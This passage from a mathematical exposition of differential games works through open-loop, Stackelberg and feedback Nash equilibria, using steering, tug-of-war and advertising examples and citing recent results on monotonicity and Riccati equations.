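A pair of plans (u1*, u2*) is an open-loop Nash equilibrium if

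J1(u1, u2*) ≤ J1(u1*, u2*) for every plan u1, and

J2(u1*, u2) ≤ J2(u1*, u2*) for every plan u2.

If player 1 deviates, the state takes a different path, but player 2 continues with u2*. Player 1 therefore faces a single-player control problem in which u2*(t) is a known function of time. Player 2 faces a similar problem in which u1*(t) is known. One has to solve the two problems together, because the solution of each appears in the other.

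### Pontryagin's principle with two players

An open-loop player needs the best path from only one starting state, so the player doesn't have to compute a value function for every state. Pontryagin's maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and colleagues developed in the 1950s, gives conditions that hold along the best path.

Suppose u1* is player 1's best reply to u2*, and x(t) is the resulting path. Player 1's adjoint variable, q1(t), is the gain in player 1's remaining payoff, per unit of displacement, from a small increase in the state at time t if both plans stay the same. At the final time only the terminal reward remains, so q1(T) = ψ1′(x(T)).

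Before that, a small displacement y of the state changes at the rate (∂f/∂x)y and adds (∂L1/∂x)y to the running cost per unit of time. Its effect on the remaining payoff is q1 y, which changes only as the game passes through that running cost, so d(q1 y)/dt = (∂L1/∂x)y. Expanding the left side and dividing by y gives the equation for q1:

dq1/dt = −q1 ∂f/∂x + ∂L1/∂x.

Suppose player 1 replaces the planned control with another value w for a short time h. This moves the state by an extra h(f(w) − f(u1*)), which is worth q1 per unit, and adds h(L1(w) − L1(u1*)) to the cost. Since u1* is optimal, the change cannot bring a net gain. Hence, at almost every time, u1* maximises q1 f − L1 over all controls available to player 1 at that moment.

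The same reasoning applies to player 2. Together, the conditions are

dx/dt = f(t, x, u1, u2), x(0) = x0,

dq1/dt = −q1 ∂f/∂x + ∂L1/∂x, q1(T) = ψ1′(x(T)),

dq2/dt = −q2 ∂f/∂x + ∂L2/∂x, q2(T) = ψ2′(x(T)).

At each instant, the controls u1 and u2 form a Nash equilibrium of the static game in which player i maximises q_i f − L_i. Bressan assumes that this static game always has exactly one equilibrium. It does if the controls enter f linearly and do not multiply each other, each running cost L_i is the sum of a part that depends on u1 and a part that depends on u2, and the part of L_i that depends on u_i is strictly convex and grows faster than linearly.

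In the advertising game, let q_i be the value to firm i of an extra unit of its own market share. Firm 1 then advertises with effort u1 = (1 − x)q1/c1 and firm 2 with effort u2 = x q2/c2, and

dq_i/dt = (u1 + u2)q_i − a_i, q_i(T) = S_i.

An extra unit of market share earns firm i a_i per unit of time, but this extra share decays at the rate u1 + u2 because the rival's advertising wins some of the extra customers back and the firm's own advertising has fewer customers left to win.

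### The two small games

In the steering game, neither f nor the running costs depend on the state, so q1 and q2 are constant, and both equal −x(1). Player i maximises q_i w − w²/2, which gives u_i = q_i = −x(1). Starting from x(0) = 1, the state therefore ends at

x(1) = 1 − 2x(1), so x(1) = 1/3.

Each player uses the control −1/3 throughout and has an objective value of 1/9, with 1/18 from the final distance and 1/18 from effort. To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose player 2 keeps to −1/3 and player 1 uses a constant control c. Player 1's objective is then (2/3 + c)²/2 + c²/2, which is smallest at c = −1/3.

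In the tug-of-war game the terminal rewards are x(T) and −x(T), so q1 = 1 and q2 = −1 whatever the state. Player 1 pulls with u1 = 1 and player 2 with u2 = −1, so the state does not move, and over one unit of time each player loses 1/2 in effort. Each would be better off by 1/2 if neither pulled.

### Solving from both ends

These two games are unusually easy. In general, we know x at the start, but we know q1 and q2 only at the end, where they depend on the unknown final state. This is a two-point boundary-value problem. In the shooting method, a common numerical approach, we guess the starting values of q1 and q2, solve the equations forward, measure the error in the end conditions, and adjust the guess. In the steering game, if we guess q1 = q2 = p, the state ends at 1 + 2p, and the end condition p = −(1 + 2p) gives p = −1/3. With two players and n state variables, there are 2n numbers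 to guess. The error at the end can be a highly nonlinear function of the guess, and there may be several solutions or none.

This difficulty is different from that of an ill-posed partial differential equation. If the functions in the equations are smooth and the solution does not blow up, the starting values of x, q1 and q2 determine exactly one solution, and a small error in those values grows by at most a finite factor by time T. In an ill-posed partial differential equation, the data are a whole function of x, and errors in them can oscillate arbitrarily fast. Faster oscillations grow more, so no finite factor bounds the growth.

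A boundary-value problem can still behave badly for particular data. Suppose we change the terminal reward in the steering game to −k x(1)²/2, where k = 1 gives the original game and a negative k means that both players want the state far from zero. The same steps give u_i = −k x(1) and

x(1) = x(0)/(1 + 2k).

At k = −1/2 the end condition becomes x(1) = x(0) + x(1), which has no solution if x(0) = 1 and is satisfied by every value of x(1) if x(0) = 0. The outcome is extremely sensitive to k only near this value. For example, from x(0) = 1 the state ends at 50 if k = −0.49 and at −50 if k = −0.51.

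### Necessary but not sufficient

Every open-loop Nash equilibrium satisfies Pontryagin's conditions, but a solution of these conditions may not be an equilibrium. For example, if k = −2 and x(0) = 0, each player's payoff is x(1)² minus the integral of u_i²/2. The only solution of the conditions is for both players to use zero control, which gives each a payoff of zero. But if player 1 switches to a constant control c, the state ends at c and player 1 gets c² − c²/2 = c²/2. Zero is therefore player 1's worst constant control, and the payoff from switching has no upper bound. Zero control still satisfies the conditions because a small change in a player's control has no first-order effect on that player's payoff.

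A solution is optimal if the set of controls is convex and both the terminal reward and the maximum of q f − L over the player's controls are concave functions of the state. Bressan states this theorem for one player, and in a game one can apply it to each player in turn. The original steering game meets these conditions, so its solution is an equilibrium.

Bressan calls the requirements very restrictive, and even the advertising game does not meet them. Maximising over firm 1's advertising gives a term (1 − x)²q1²/(2c1), which is convex in x, so the theorem does not guarantee that a solution is an equilibrium.

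### Re-planning and disturbances

Suppose the players in the steering game follow their plans until t = 1/2, when the state has reached 2/3, and then reconsider. From a state x with time s remaining, the calculation above gives x(1) = x/(1 + 2s). With x = 2/3 and s = 1/2, this is again 1/3, so the new plans are the same as the old ones. This holds for open-loop equilibria in general, because a player who could gain by deviating in the second half of the game could also have gained by planning that deviation at the start.

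The argument only works if the state is where the plans predicted. Suppose an unexpected disturbance puts the state at 1 instead of 2/3 at t = 1/2. If both players keep to −1/3, the state ends at 2/3 and each player's remaining cost is 1/4. If player 1 switches to −5/9 while player 2 keeps to −1/3, the state ends at 5/9 and player 1's remaining cost falls to 25/108, about 0.23. The old plans are therefore no longer an equilibrium. In the new equilibrium, both players use −1/2, the state ends at 1/2, and each player's remaining cost is 3/16.

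Players who re-plan continually would use the control

u_i = −x/(3 − 2t)

at time t and state x. This rule turns the open-loop equilibrium into a function of the current state. Sassano, Mylvaganam and Astolfi (2022), in *On the analysis of open-loop Nash equilibria admitting a feedback synthesis*, study when such a rule exists for nonlinear games in which the controls enter the dynamics linearly and the costs quadratically. They look for a surface in the combined space of states and adjoint variables that the system never leaves. On such a surface the state determines the adjoints, and the adjoints determine the controls. In the steering game the surface is q_i = −x/(3 − 2t). In general, they find it by solving linear first-order partial differential equations.

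The rule gives the open-loop equilibrium from every starting point, but it is not a feedback Nash equilibrium. If player 2 follows it, player 2 pushes harder whenever the state is further from zero. Player 1 can therefore lower its cost from 1/9, or 0.111, to about 0.108 by pushing less at the beginning. A player who re-plans treats the other's latest plan as fixed, although the other player will revise it too. The feedback equilibrium of the steering game accounts for these reactions and has a different solution.

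Re-planning is still useful in practice because open-loop games are easier to solve than feedback games when states and controls are constrained. The method, called model predictive control, solves the game over a limited horizon, carries out the first part of the plan, and solves again. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses it to approximate feedback equilibria over an infinite horizon. The paper adjusts the horizon and terminal costs of the open-loop games so that their solutions come closer to meeting the conditions for a feedback equilibrium. For games without constraints, it gives an upper bound on how far the resulting path can be from the feedback equilibrium's path.

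### Monotone games

The steering game with a negative k goes wrong because the further one player pushes the state from zero, the more the other gains by pushing it in the same direction. Recent work excludes this reinforcement with a condition called displacement monotonicity, which applies to games where each player steers their own state.

To check the condition, we compare any two configurations of the players' states. For each player, we multiply the difference in their own state by the difference in their marginal cost, which is the derivative of their cost with respect to their own state. The costs are monotone if the sum of these products over all players is never negative. Roughly, as the players move in some direction, their combined marginal cost of moving further that way does not fall.

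The steering game fits this framework if we split the state into x = y1 + y2, where player i controls dy_i/dt = u_i and each part starts at 1/2. Both players have the terminal cost k(y1 + y2)²/2 and therefore the same marginal cost, k(y1 + y2). If the two parts change by d1 and d2, the sum in the condition is

k(d1 + d2)d1 + k(d1 + d2)d2 = k(d1 + d2)².

This is never negative if k ≥ 0, so the original steering game is monotone.

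Lam and Mészáros (2026), in *Distributed Equilibria for N-Player Differential Games with Interaction through Controls*, work with a weaker condition that tolerates some violation of monotonicity if the game is short. It requires

C_a − T C_g − T² C_x/2 > 0.

C_a measures how quickly the marginal cost of effort rises with effort, and C_g and C_x measure how much the terminal and running costs violate monotonicity. In the steering game, C_a = 1 and C_x = 0. For negative k, C_g = 2|k|, because (d1 + d2)² is at most 2(d1² + d2²). With T = 1, the condition is 1 − 2|k| > 0, or k > −1/2. The equilibrium stopped being unique at exactly k = −1/2.

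Under this condition and some smoothness and growth assumptions, Lam and Mészáros prove that there is at most one equilibrium of the type they study, and that a small change in the starting states changes the equilibrium paths by at most a constant multiple of that amount. Existence requires convex costs and a limit on how much the other players' controls affect a player's marginal cost of effort. Together, these results show that the problem is well-posed for any number of players, including in games without noise. Lam and Mészáros believe theirs is the first existence proof for such games when the players' costs depend on each other's controls.

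Lam and Mészáros study "distributed" equilibria, in which each player's rule depends on time and that player's own state but not on the other players' states. Without noise, each player can predict their own state from the start, so these rules amount to plans fixed at the start. Lam and Mészáros prove that these plans form an open-loop equilibrium.

They also give an example with infinitely many players that breaks down in the same way as the steering game. Each player wants to finish at a fixed multiple of the crowd's average position. For one critical value of the multiple, which depends on the length of the game, the condition fails, and there are infinitely many equilibria if the average starts at zero. The crowd can drift in either direction, and following it is optimal for each player.

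Monotonicity also helps in long games. Cohen and Zitridis (2026), in *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity*, study games with noise, where an open-loop plan may depend on the noise so far but does not react to another player's deviation. They assume that running costs are strongly convex in both state and control, and prove that there is exactly one open-loop equilibrium however long the game lasts. Under their assumptions, Pontryagin's conditions are sufficient as well as necessary.

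The existence proof constructs the equilibrium step by step, starting from any plans. Each step computes each player's marginal cost of effort, including its effect on later costs, and moves every plan slightly in the direction that lowers that player's cost. Monotonicity guarantees that the plans converge to the equilibrium. The steering game has no running cost on the state, so it falls outside the proof's assumptions, but the procedure works there too. If both players start from zero and use a step size of 1/4, the controls become −1/4, then −5/16, and approach −1/3, with the error shrinking by a factor of four each time.

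Cohen and Zitridis also show that changing the terminal costs changes the adjoint variables by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the time remaining. In their simplest example, a single player minimizes the integral of (x² + u²)/2 with no terminal cost. The optimal control is −x tanh(T − t), which is about −0.76x with one unit of time left, −0.995x with three units left, and practically −x before that. The end of the game therefore matters little until it is close, and a longer horizon does not make the equilibrium more sensitive to the terminal data.

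How close an open-loop equilibrium is to a feedback equilibrium depends on how strongly the players affect each other. Cirant, Jackson and Redaelli (2025), in *A non-asymptotic approach to monotone stochastic differential games with many players*, prove that in monotone games with noise the two lead to similar paths when the players interact weakly. If each of N players is affected only by the average of the others, the expected squared distance between the two sets of paths, summed over all players, is of order 1/N, because a single player hardly moves the average and so the others have little to react to. Cirant and colleagues consider feedback strategies the most natural model but often the hardest to handle, and they use the simpler open-loop equations to approximate them.

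## Stackelberg equilibria: one player commits first

In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's strategy as given. A Stackelberg leader commits first, knowing that the follower's strategy will depend on that commitment. In continuous time, three different solutions are called Stackelberg equilibria, because the leader can commit for the whole game or only for an instant, and can announce either a plan or a rule.

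In an open-loop Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader (player 1 throughout this section) announces a control u1(t) for the whole game, and the follower replies with the best plan against it. In a feedback Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader moves first at every instant, and the follower replies to the leader's current control and the current state. In a global closed-loop Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader starts by announcing a rule for the whole game, which may depend on the current state or on the entire past. Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi (2012), in *The Maximum Principle for Global Solutions of Stochastic Stackelberg Differential Games*, describe the leader's advantage as instantaneous in the feedback case and global in the open-loop and closed-loop cases.

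### Announcing a plan

Once the leader has announced u1(t), the follower has a one-player problem. By Pontryagin's principle, the follower's control at each moment maximises q2 f − L2, where q2 is the follower's adjoint variable. Suppose there is always exactly one such control, which depends on t, x, u1 and q2.

The adjoint q2 measures what a small displacement of the state is worth to the follower over the rest of the game, so it depends on what the leader will do later. The leader can therefore influence the follower's present control by announcing future actions. To take this into account, the leader treats q2 as a second state variable and maximises J1 subject to

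dx/dt = f, x(0) = x0,

dq2/dt = −q2 ∂f/∂x + ∂L2/∂x, q2(T) = ψ2′(x(T)),

with the follower's reply substituted for u2 everywhere. This is a control problem with one decision-maker, but x has a condition at the start and q2 has one at the end.

The leader needs a multiplier for each state variable. Let λ be the multiplier for x and μ the one for q2, and write F and G for the right-hand sides of the two equations above. Bressan shows that, apart from degenerate cases, the leader's control must maximise λF + μG − L1, with

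dλ/dt = −λ ∂F/∂x − μ ∂G/∂x + ∂L1/∂x, λ(T) = ψ1′(x(T)) − μ(T) ψ2″(x(T)),

dμ/dt = −λ ∂F/∂q2 − μ ∂G/∂q2 + ∂L1/∂q2, μ(0) = 0.

The condition at time T has an extra term because changing the final state also changes the value that q2 must reach. The condition μ(0) = 0 holds because q2(0) is not prescribed. The leader's plan determines q2(0), and the plan would not be optimal if a small change in q2(0) could improve the leader's payoff.

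In the steering game, the follower's control is u2 = q2 with q2 constant, as in the open-loop Nash equilibrium. Hence F = u1 + q2 and G = 0, which gives u1 = λ with λ constant, and μ(t) = −λt. The terminal condition is λ = −x(1) + μ(1) = −x(1) − λ, so

u1 = −x(1)/2 and u2 = −x(1).

With x(0) = 1, the final state satisfies x(1) = 1 − 3x(1)/2, so x(1) = 0.4. The leader's control is −1/5 throughout, and the follower's is −2/5. The leader's cost is 0.08 for the final distance plus 0.02 for effort, or 0.10 in total. The follower's cost is 0.08 for the final distance plus 0.08 for effort, or 0.16. In the open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player's cost was 1/9, or about 0.111.

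The leader does so little because the follower offsets half of its effort. If the leader uses a constant control c, the follower replies with −x(1), so the state ends at (1 + c)/2. Each unit of the leader's effort therefore moves the final state only half as far as it would against a fixed plan, and the leader leaves more of the work to the follower.

If the follower's best reply is unique, an open-loop leader never does worse than in an open-loop Nash equilibrium, because the leader can always announce the Nash plan. Sometimes the leader does no better. In the tug-of-war game, q2 = −1 whatever the leader announces, so the follower pulls with −1 and the leader's best plan is still to pull with 1.

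### Time inconsistency

Halfway through the steering game, the state has reached 0.7. Suppose the leader can now announce a new plan for the remaining half. If the leader uses c from here on, the follower again replies with −x(1), and the state ends at

x(1) = (0.7 + c/2)/1.5.

The leader's remaining cost, x(1)²/2 + c²/4, is smallest at c = −0.7/2.75, or about −0.2545. The leader would therefore replace the announced −0.2 with this stronger control.

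This happens because the follower has less time left to react. At the start, the follower undoes half of any extra push by the leader. With half the game left, the follower can undo only a third, and just before the end almost nothing. With time s remaining, a leader who is free to choose a new plan uses 1/(1 + s) times the follower's control. This fraction is one half at the start, two thirds at the midpoint and nearly one at the end.

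The change lowers the leader's cost only if the follower doesn't expect it. If the follower expects −0.2 throughout and the leader switches at the midpoint, the leader's total cost falls from 0.1000 to about 0.0991. If the leader announces the same switch at the start, the follower does less from the beginning and the leader's cost rises to about 0.1008. The leader therefore does better by announcing the best plan and then departing from it at the midpoint.

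A solution is time-consistent if solving the game again from any state it reaches gives the rest of the same solution. The open-loop Nash equilibrium has this property, but the open-loop Stackelberg equilibrium generally does not. The multiplier μ shows why. In the steering game q2 = −x(1), so q2 gives the follower the final state. At the start the leader is free to choose q2, and μ = 0. By time t the follower has already acted on q2, and μ has risen to 0.2t, which means the leader would now gain from changing q2. A leader who re-plans can choose q2 again, which resets μ to zero and changes the solution.

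Lü, Ma and Wang (2026) prove this in *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* for a class of games with one state variable, linear dynamics and quadratic costs. If the leader's plan stayed optimal at every later time, μ would always be zero. The equation for μ would then force λ to be zero, so the leader would never act. The remaining equations would force the state to be zero throughout, which is impossible if the game starts from a nonzero state. They credit Simaan and Cruz with first observing time inconsistency in these games, in a discrete-time example from 1973.

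Tax policy has the same difficulty. In an example of Bressan's, a government announces a capital tax rate u1(t) and capitalists then choose their consumption u2(t). Their wealth follows

dx/dt = a x − u1 x − u2.

The capitalists value final wealth and consumption, and the government values their final wealth, with weight b, and the tax revenue. Both utilities are logarithmic, with weights k1 for revenue and k2 for consumption. The capitalists consume k2/q2, where q2 is the amount that a unit of wealth will grow to by time T after tax. High taxes later on reduce q2, so the capitalists consume more and save less now. The government's best tax rate to announce is

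u1 = k1/(λx − μ q2),

where μ is zero at the start and negative afterwards. Just before the end, the announced rate is close to k1/(b x(T) − μ(T)), but a government that could choose again would set it close to k1/(b x(T)), which is higher. A promise of moderate taxes encourages saving, and after the capitalists have saved, the government would gain by taxing them more.

### Moving first at every instant

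The feedback version removes this temptation by limiting how long each commitment lasts. Divide the game into short steps and work backward from the end. At each step the leader announces a control for that step only, the follower replies, and both know what the remaining game is worth to them from each state. As the steps shrink, the players are in effect playing a static Stackelberg game at each instant with payoffs

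q1 f(t, x, u1, u2) − L1(t, x, u1, u2) and q2 f(t, x, u1, u2) − L2(t, x, u1, u2),

where q_i now stands for the slope ∂V_i/∂x of player i's value function. The follower maximises the second payoff for each u1, and the leader maximises the first, knowing the follower's reply. If u1* and u2* are the resulting controls, the value functions satisfy

∂V_i/∂t + ∂V_i/∂x · f(t, x, u1*, u2*) = L_i(t, x, u1*, u2*), V_i(T, x) = ψ_i(x),

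for i = 1, 2. The solution is time-consistent by construction, because each step is already optimal given what follows.

Committing first for only an instant often gives the leader no advantage. Suppose the dynamics and the running costs separate, so that each is a sum of a term in u1 and a term in u2. The follower's best control then does not depend on u1, so the leader maximises only the terms in u1, as in a Nash equilibrium. Bressan notes that the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide in this case. Both the steering game and the tug-of-war game separate, so their feedback Stackelberg equilibria are their feedback Nash equilibria.

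The Nash and Stackelberg solutions differ if the controls interact. Suppose the follower's running cost in the steering game is instead u2²/2 + u1u2/2, which penalizes pushing in the same direction as the leader. The follower then replies with u2 = q2 − u1/2. In the instantaneous Nash equilibrium, the leader takes u2 as given and chooses u1 = q1. A Stackelberg leader knows that the follower will cancel half of any push, and chooses u1 = q1/2.

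Having one player commit first does not make the equations easier to solve reliably. When the controls separate, the Hamilton-Jacobi system is the same as the one for feedback Nash equilibria, so it has the same defects. When they do not, Bressan concludes that the system is still generically ill-posed, because the slopes of the two value functions remain coupled in much the same way.

### Computing feedback Stackelberg equilibria

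Most progress has come in linear-quadratic games, where the players can look for value functions that are quadratic polynomials with a few time-dependent coefficients. The partial differential equations then reduce to ordinary differential equations for these coefficients. These are Riccati equations, which contain squares and products of the unknowns, such as dk/dt = k² from the one-player problem in the first section. The coefficients can become infinite before the backward calculation reaches time 0, so a solution may not exist for the whole game.

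Lü and colleagues study this question for games with random noise. Each player minimises a combination of their own effort and the state's distance from zero, and the controls may affect the size of the noise as well as the direction in which the state moves. The leader uses a rule that is linear in the state, u1 = Θ1(t)x. The follower's best reply is also linear, and its Riccati equation depends on the leader's rule at all later times. A leader who optimised only once, at the start, would therefore again be tempted to change the rule later. To prevent this, they require that, from every time and state, the leader cannot gain to first order by changing the rule for a short interval, taking the follower's reply into account.

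This condition gives two coupled Riccati equations, the same ones that follow from the instantaneous game. Başar and Haurie derived the continuous-time equations in the 1980s by letting the time steps shrink, but justifying this limit remained an open problem. The new derivation does not need the limit.

Lü and colleagues then prove that the Riccati equations have exactly one solution on any finite time interval in each of these cases:

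- There is one state variable, and the follower's control affects the noise with a strength that stays away from zero.
- There is one state variable, and the follower's control does not affect the noise.
- There are several state variables, the follower does not affect the noise but can push the state in every direction, and the follower's coefficients vary smoothly with time.

Earlier results required a short game and noise that neither player could affect. In the two cases where the follower does not affect the noise, the follower's reply does not depend on the leader's current control, so the Stackelberg equilibria are also feedback Nash equilibria. The steering game is an example of the second case.

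These theorems are consistent with the ill-posedness of the general equations because they concern quadratic value functions. A few numbers describe such a function, whereas a general change in the terminal rewards can be any function of the state. Lü and colleagues leave open whether the same games also have equilibria with nonlinear rules.

### Announcing a rule for the whole game

A leader who can observe the state and commit to a rule for the whole game has much more power. The follower must consider that every action changes the state and that the leader's rule will respond. *Feedback Stackelberg-Nash equilibria in difference games with quasi-hierarchical interactions and inequality constraints* (2025) attributes the difficulty of computing such solutions to the infinite-dimensional sets of possible reactions.

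Hernández, Hernández-Santibáñez and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games*, compare what the leader can achieve with different information in a game where the state x follows dx/dt = u1 + u2 plus random noise. Suppose x starts at 0, the game lasts one unit of time, and player i receives x(1) minus the integral of u_i²/2. The follower's control must lie between 0 and 2 and the leader's between −2 and 2. In both the open-loop and the feedback equilibrium, each player uses 1 throughout and expects a payoff of 1.5.

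Now let the leader announce the rule

u1 = 1 + k(x − x̂),

where x̂ is the state that would result if the follower behaved as the leader wants, given the noise so far. If the follower raises the state a little at time t, the leader's rule magnifies the gain by a factor of e^(k(1−t)) by the end of the game. The follower therefore uses e^(k(1−t)), or 2 if this is larger. In equilibrium x = x̂, so the leader still uses only 1. With k = 1, the leader expects about 2.11 and the follower 1.25.

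A steeper rule benefits the leader more and has no drawback as long as the follower complies. The equations for the leader's optimal rule therefore make the slope k as large as possible, and Bensoussan and colleagues impose a bound on k to obtain a solution. In the example, Hernández and colleagues prove that the rule gives an equilibrium for k up to about 1.01. Beyond that, the leader's control might have to leave its allowed range.

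The leader can do better still by observing the whole path of both the state and the noise. The leader can then infer the follower's control from the part of the state's movement that neither the leader's control nor the noise explains. The leader demands that the follower use a control of 2, and lowers their own control from 1 to 1/2 or less whenever the follower uses anything else. The follower complies and expects a payoff of 1, while the leader expects 2.5, the most the leader could get by choosing both controls.

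If the leader sees the state but not the noise, it cannot deduce exactly what the follower did, because a low state might result from bad luck. For this case, Hernández and colleagues treat the follower's expected remaining payoff as a second state variable, which must equal the follower's terminal reward at the end of the game. The leader chooses how strongly this payoff responds to the state. In their numerical examples with a wide enough range for the leader's control, the leader did better than with a rule of the form above, but worse than when it could see the noise.

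### Threats and commitment

In the steering game, the leader would most like the follower to do all the steering. If u1 = 0 and u2 = −1, the state moves from 1 to 0 along the line x = 1 − t, and the leader's cost is 0 while the follower's is 1/2. A leader with memory can enforce this outcome by announcing that it will do nothing as long as the state has stayed on the line. If the state leaves the line when time s remains, the leader will push it upward, away from zero, at the constant rate 1/√s until the end.

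When the follower leaves the line, the state is at s, and the leader will add √s to it. The follower's best reply to this push costs

s(1 + √s)²/(2(1 + s)).

Staying on the line would have cost the follower s/2, which is less than the cost of leaving because (1 + √s)² > 1 + s. The follower therefore never gains by leaving. At the start of the game, refusing costs the follower 1 and complying costs 1/2.

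| Solution of the steering game | u1 | u2 | x(1) | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop Nash | −1/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Open-loop Stackelberg | −1/5 | −2/5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Global closed-loop Stackelberg | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the tug-of-war game, this method gives the leader no best outcome. The leader can force the follower to pull upward at any chosen rate by threatening to pull upward even harder, and a higher rate is always better for the leader. A solution exists only if the controls are bounded.

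Başar and Selbuz showed in 1979 how a leader can use memory in discrete-time linear-quadratic games. It is enough for the leader's control to depend on the current state and the previous one, because two successive states show what the follower did between them. Başar and Olsder extended the idea to continuous time in 1980. In their rule the leader's control is a linear combination of the current state, the starting state and a variable y, which follows

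dy/dt = C(t)y + D(t)x, y(0) = 0,

and so keeps a weighted record of past states. With suitable coefficients, the follower's own best reply minimises the leader's cost over both players' controls.

In the 2026 lecture, Başar explained that the method works because Nash equilibria with memory are not unique. Many rules give the same controls on the intended path and differ only off it, so the leader can choose one that leaves the follower worse off after any deviation. *Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategy for Linear-Quadratic Leader-Follower Game* (2022) derives linear rules with one step of memory from Riccati equations, and these rules outperform the feedback strategy in its numerical examples.

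All of these solutions depend on the follower believing that the leader will carry out the threat. Suppose the follower in the steering game refuses at the start. The leader's rule is then to push with +1 throughout. The follower replies with −1, the state ends where it began, and the leader's cost is 1. If the leader dropped the threat and announced the open-loop Stackelberg plan, the cost would be 0.10. A follower who expects the leader to reconsider will therefore refuse, so the leader needs a way to make the rule binding, such as a contract that a court will enforce.

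## Feedback Nash equilibria and strategies with memory

If both players can observe the state and neither can commit to a strategy, each must expect the other to do whatever is best from the current state onwards. The solution concept is then the feedback Nash equilibrium, a pair of rules u1*(t, x) and u2*(t, x) that are best replies to each other starting from any time and state.

In Bressan's definition, player 1's rule must solve the following problem for every starting time τ and state y: maximise

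ψ1(x(T)) − ∫ L1(t, x, u1, u2*(t, x)) dt

subject to dx/dt = f(t, x, u1, u2*(t, x)) and x(τ) = y. Player 2's rule must solve the corresponding problem with u1* fixed. Player 1 therefore takes player 2's rule as given, not player 2's actions.

Requiring a best reply from every state, including states that the players never expect to reach, ensures that the equilibrium survives disturbances. If a shock moves the state, the same rules are still best replies from the new state, so nobody needs to re-plan. The requirement also excludes empty threats, because a rule must be in its owner's interest even after the other player has deviated. Game theorists call this property subgame perfection, a concept due to Reinhard Selten.

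### One equation for each player

Suppose player 2's rule is known. Player 1 then has an ordinary control problem with one decision-maker, and by dynamic programming the value function V1 satisfies

∂V1/∂t + max over w of { ∂V1/∂x · f(t, x, w, u2*) − L1(t, x, w, u2*) } = 0.

Player 2's value function V2 satisfies a similar equation containing u1*. We cannot solve either equation separately, because each contains the other player's unknown rule. But at any time and state, u1* maximises the bracket in player 1's equation and u2* maximises the bracket in player 2's. Writing p_i for the slope ∂V_i/∂x, the two controls are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the static game with payoffs

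p1 f(t, x, u1, u2) − L1(t, x, u1, u2) and p2 f(t, x, u1, u2) − L2(t, x, u1, u2).

This is the static game from the open-loop problem, with slopes in place of adjoint variables. If it always has exactly one equilibrium, as Bressan assumes, its solution gives the controls as functions û1(t, x, p1, p2) and û2(t, x, p1, p2). Substituting them into the two equations gives

∂V_i/∂t + ∂V_i/∂x · f(t, x, û1, û2) = L_i(t, x, û1, û2), V_i(T, x) = ψ_i(x),

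for i = 1, 2. There is one Hamilton-Jacobi equation for each player, and each can contain the slopes of every player's value function.

In the steering game and the tug-of-war game, player i maximises p_i u_i − u_i²/2, so û_i = p_i. The equations are

∂V1/∂t + p1²/2 + p1 p2 = 0,

∂V2/∂t + p2²/2 + p1 p2 = 0.

The term p1²/2 already appeared in the one-player problem, but the product p1 p2 is new. In player 1's equation, it measures what player 2's control is worth to player 1, because player 2 moves the state at speed p2 and each unit of movement is worth p1 to player 1.

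Here each control depends only on its owner's slope, because the dynamics and costs separate. Suppose instead that player 2's running cost is u2²/2 + u1u2/2, as in the Stackelberg example. Then û1 = p1 and û2 = p2 − p1/2, so player 2 needs to know both slopes, and the equations become

∂V1/∂t + p1 p2 = 0,

∂V2/∂t + (p2 + p1/2)²/2 = 0.

In the advertising game, firm 1's effort is (1 − x)p1/c1 and firm 2's is −x p2/c2, where p2 is negative because firm 2 loses when firm 1's share x grows. Firm 1's equation is

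∂V1/∂t + a1 x + (1 − x)² p1²/(2c1) + x² p1 p2/c2 = 0,

and firm 2's is

∂V2/∂t + a2(1 − x) + x² p2²/(2c2) + (1 − x)² p1 p2/c1 = 0.

In the zero-sum version of this game, the value was a linear function of x. Linear value functions do not work here because the x² terms cannot cancel in both equations at once.

### From the equations back to the game

Suppose V1 and V2 are continuously differentiable and solve the system with its terminal conditions. Suppose also that the rules u_i*(t, x) obtained from their slopes produce exactly one path from every starting point. Then these rules form a feedback Nash equilibrium, and V1 and V2 are the players' payoffs.

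To prove this, let player 2 follow u2* while player 1 uses any control w. Along the resulting path,

dV1/dt = ∂V1/∂t + ∂V1/∂x · f(t, x, w, u2*) ≤ L1(t, x, w, u2*).

The inequality holds because player 1's equation sets the maximum of ∂V1/∂x · f − L1 over all controls equal to −∂V1/∂t. Integrating from the start to time T and using V1(T, x) = ψ1(x) gives

ψ1(x(T)) − ∫ L1 dt ≤ V1(τ, y).

The left side is player 1's payoff from w, so no control gives player 1 more than V1(τ, y). With w = u1*, the inequality becomes an equality. The same argument applies to player 2.

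The theorem requires smooth solutions but does not show that they exist. The converse also needs conditions, since Bressan derives the system only in regions where the equilibrium value functions have continuous derivatives. Viscosity solutions do not help with kinks here, because there are two unknown functions. For most games, the system cannot be solved reliably.

A solution need not be unique either. In *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, Bressan and Nguyen (2016) find that an infinite-horizon game with one state variable, linear dynamics and discounted quadratic costs generically has either one feedback equilibrium or infinitely many.

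### The two small games

In the steering game, both terminal rewards are −x²/2, so we try V1 = V2 = −k(t)x²/2. The slopes are both −kx, and each equation reduces to

dk/dt = 3k², k(1) = 1, so k = 1/(1 + 3(1 − t)) = 1/(4 − 3t).

Each player uses the rule u_i = −x/(4 − 3t). From x(0) = 1, the state is x(t) = ((4 − 3t)/4)^(2/3), which ends at about 0.397. Each player's cost is k(0)/2 = 1/8, about 0.079 from the final distance and 0.046 from effort. The solution is smooth, so by the theorem these rules form a feedback Nash equilibrium.

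The feedback strategies remain a Nash equilibrium after a disturbance. Without the disturbance, the state at t = 1/2 would be about 0.73. If something moves it to 1, both players choose the control −0.4 at that moment and continue with the same feedback rule, and neither can gain by switching to another.

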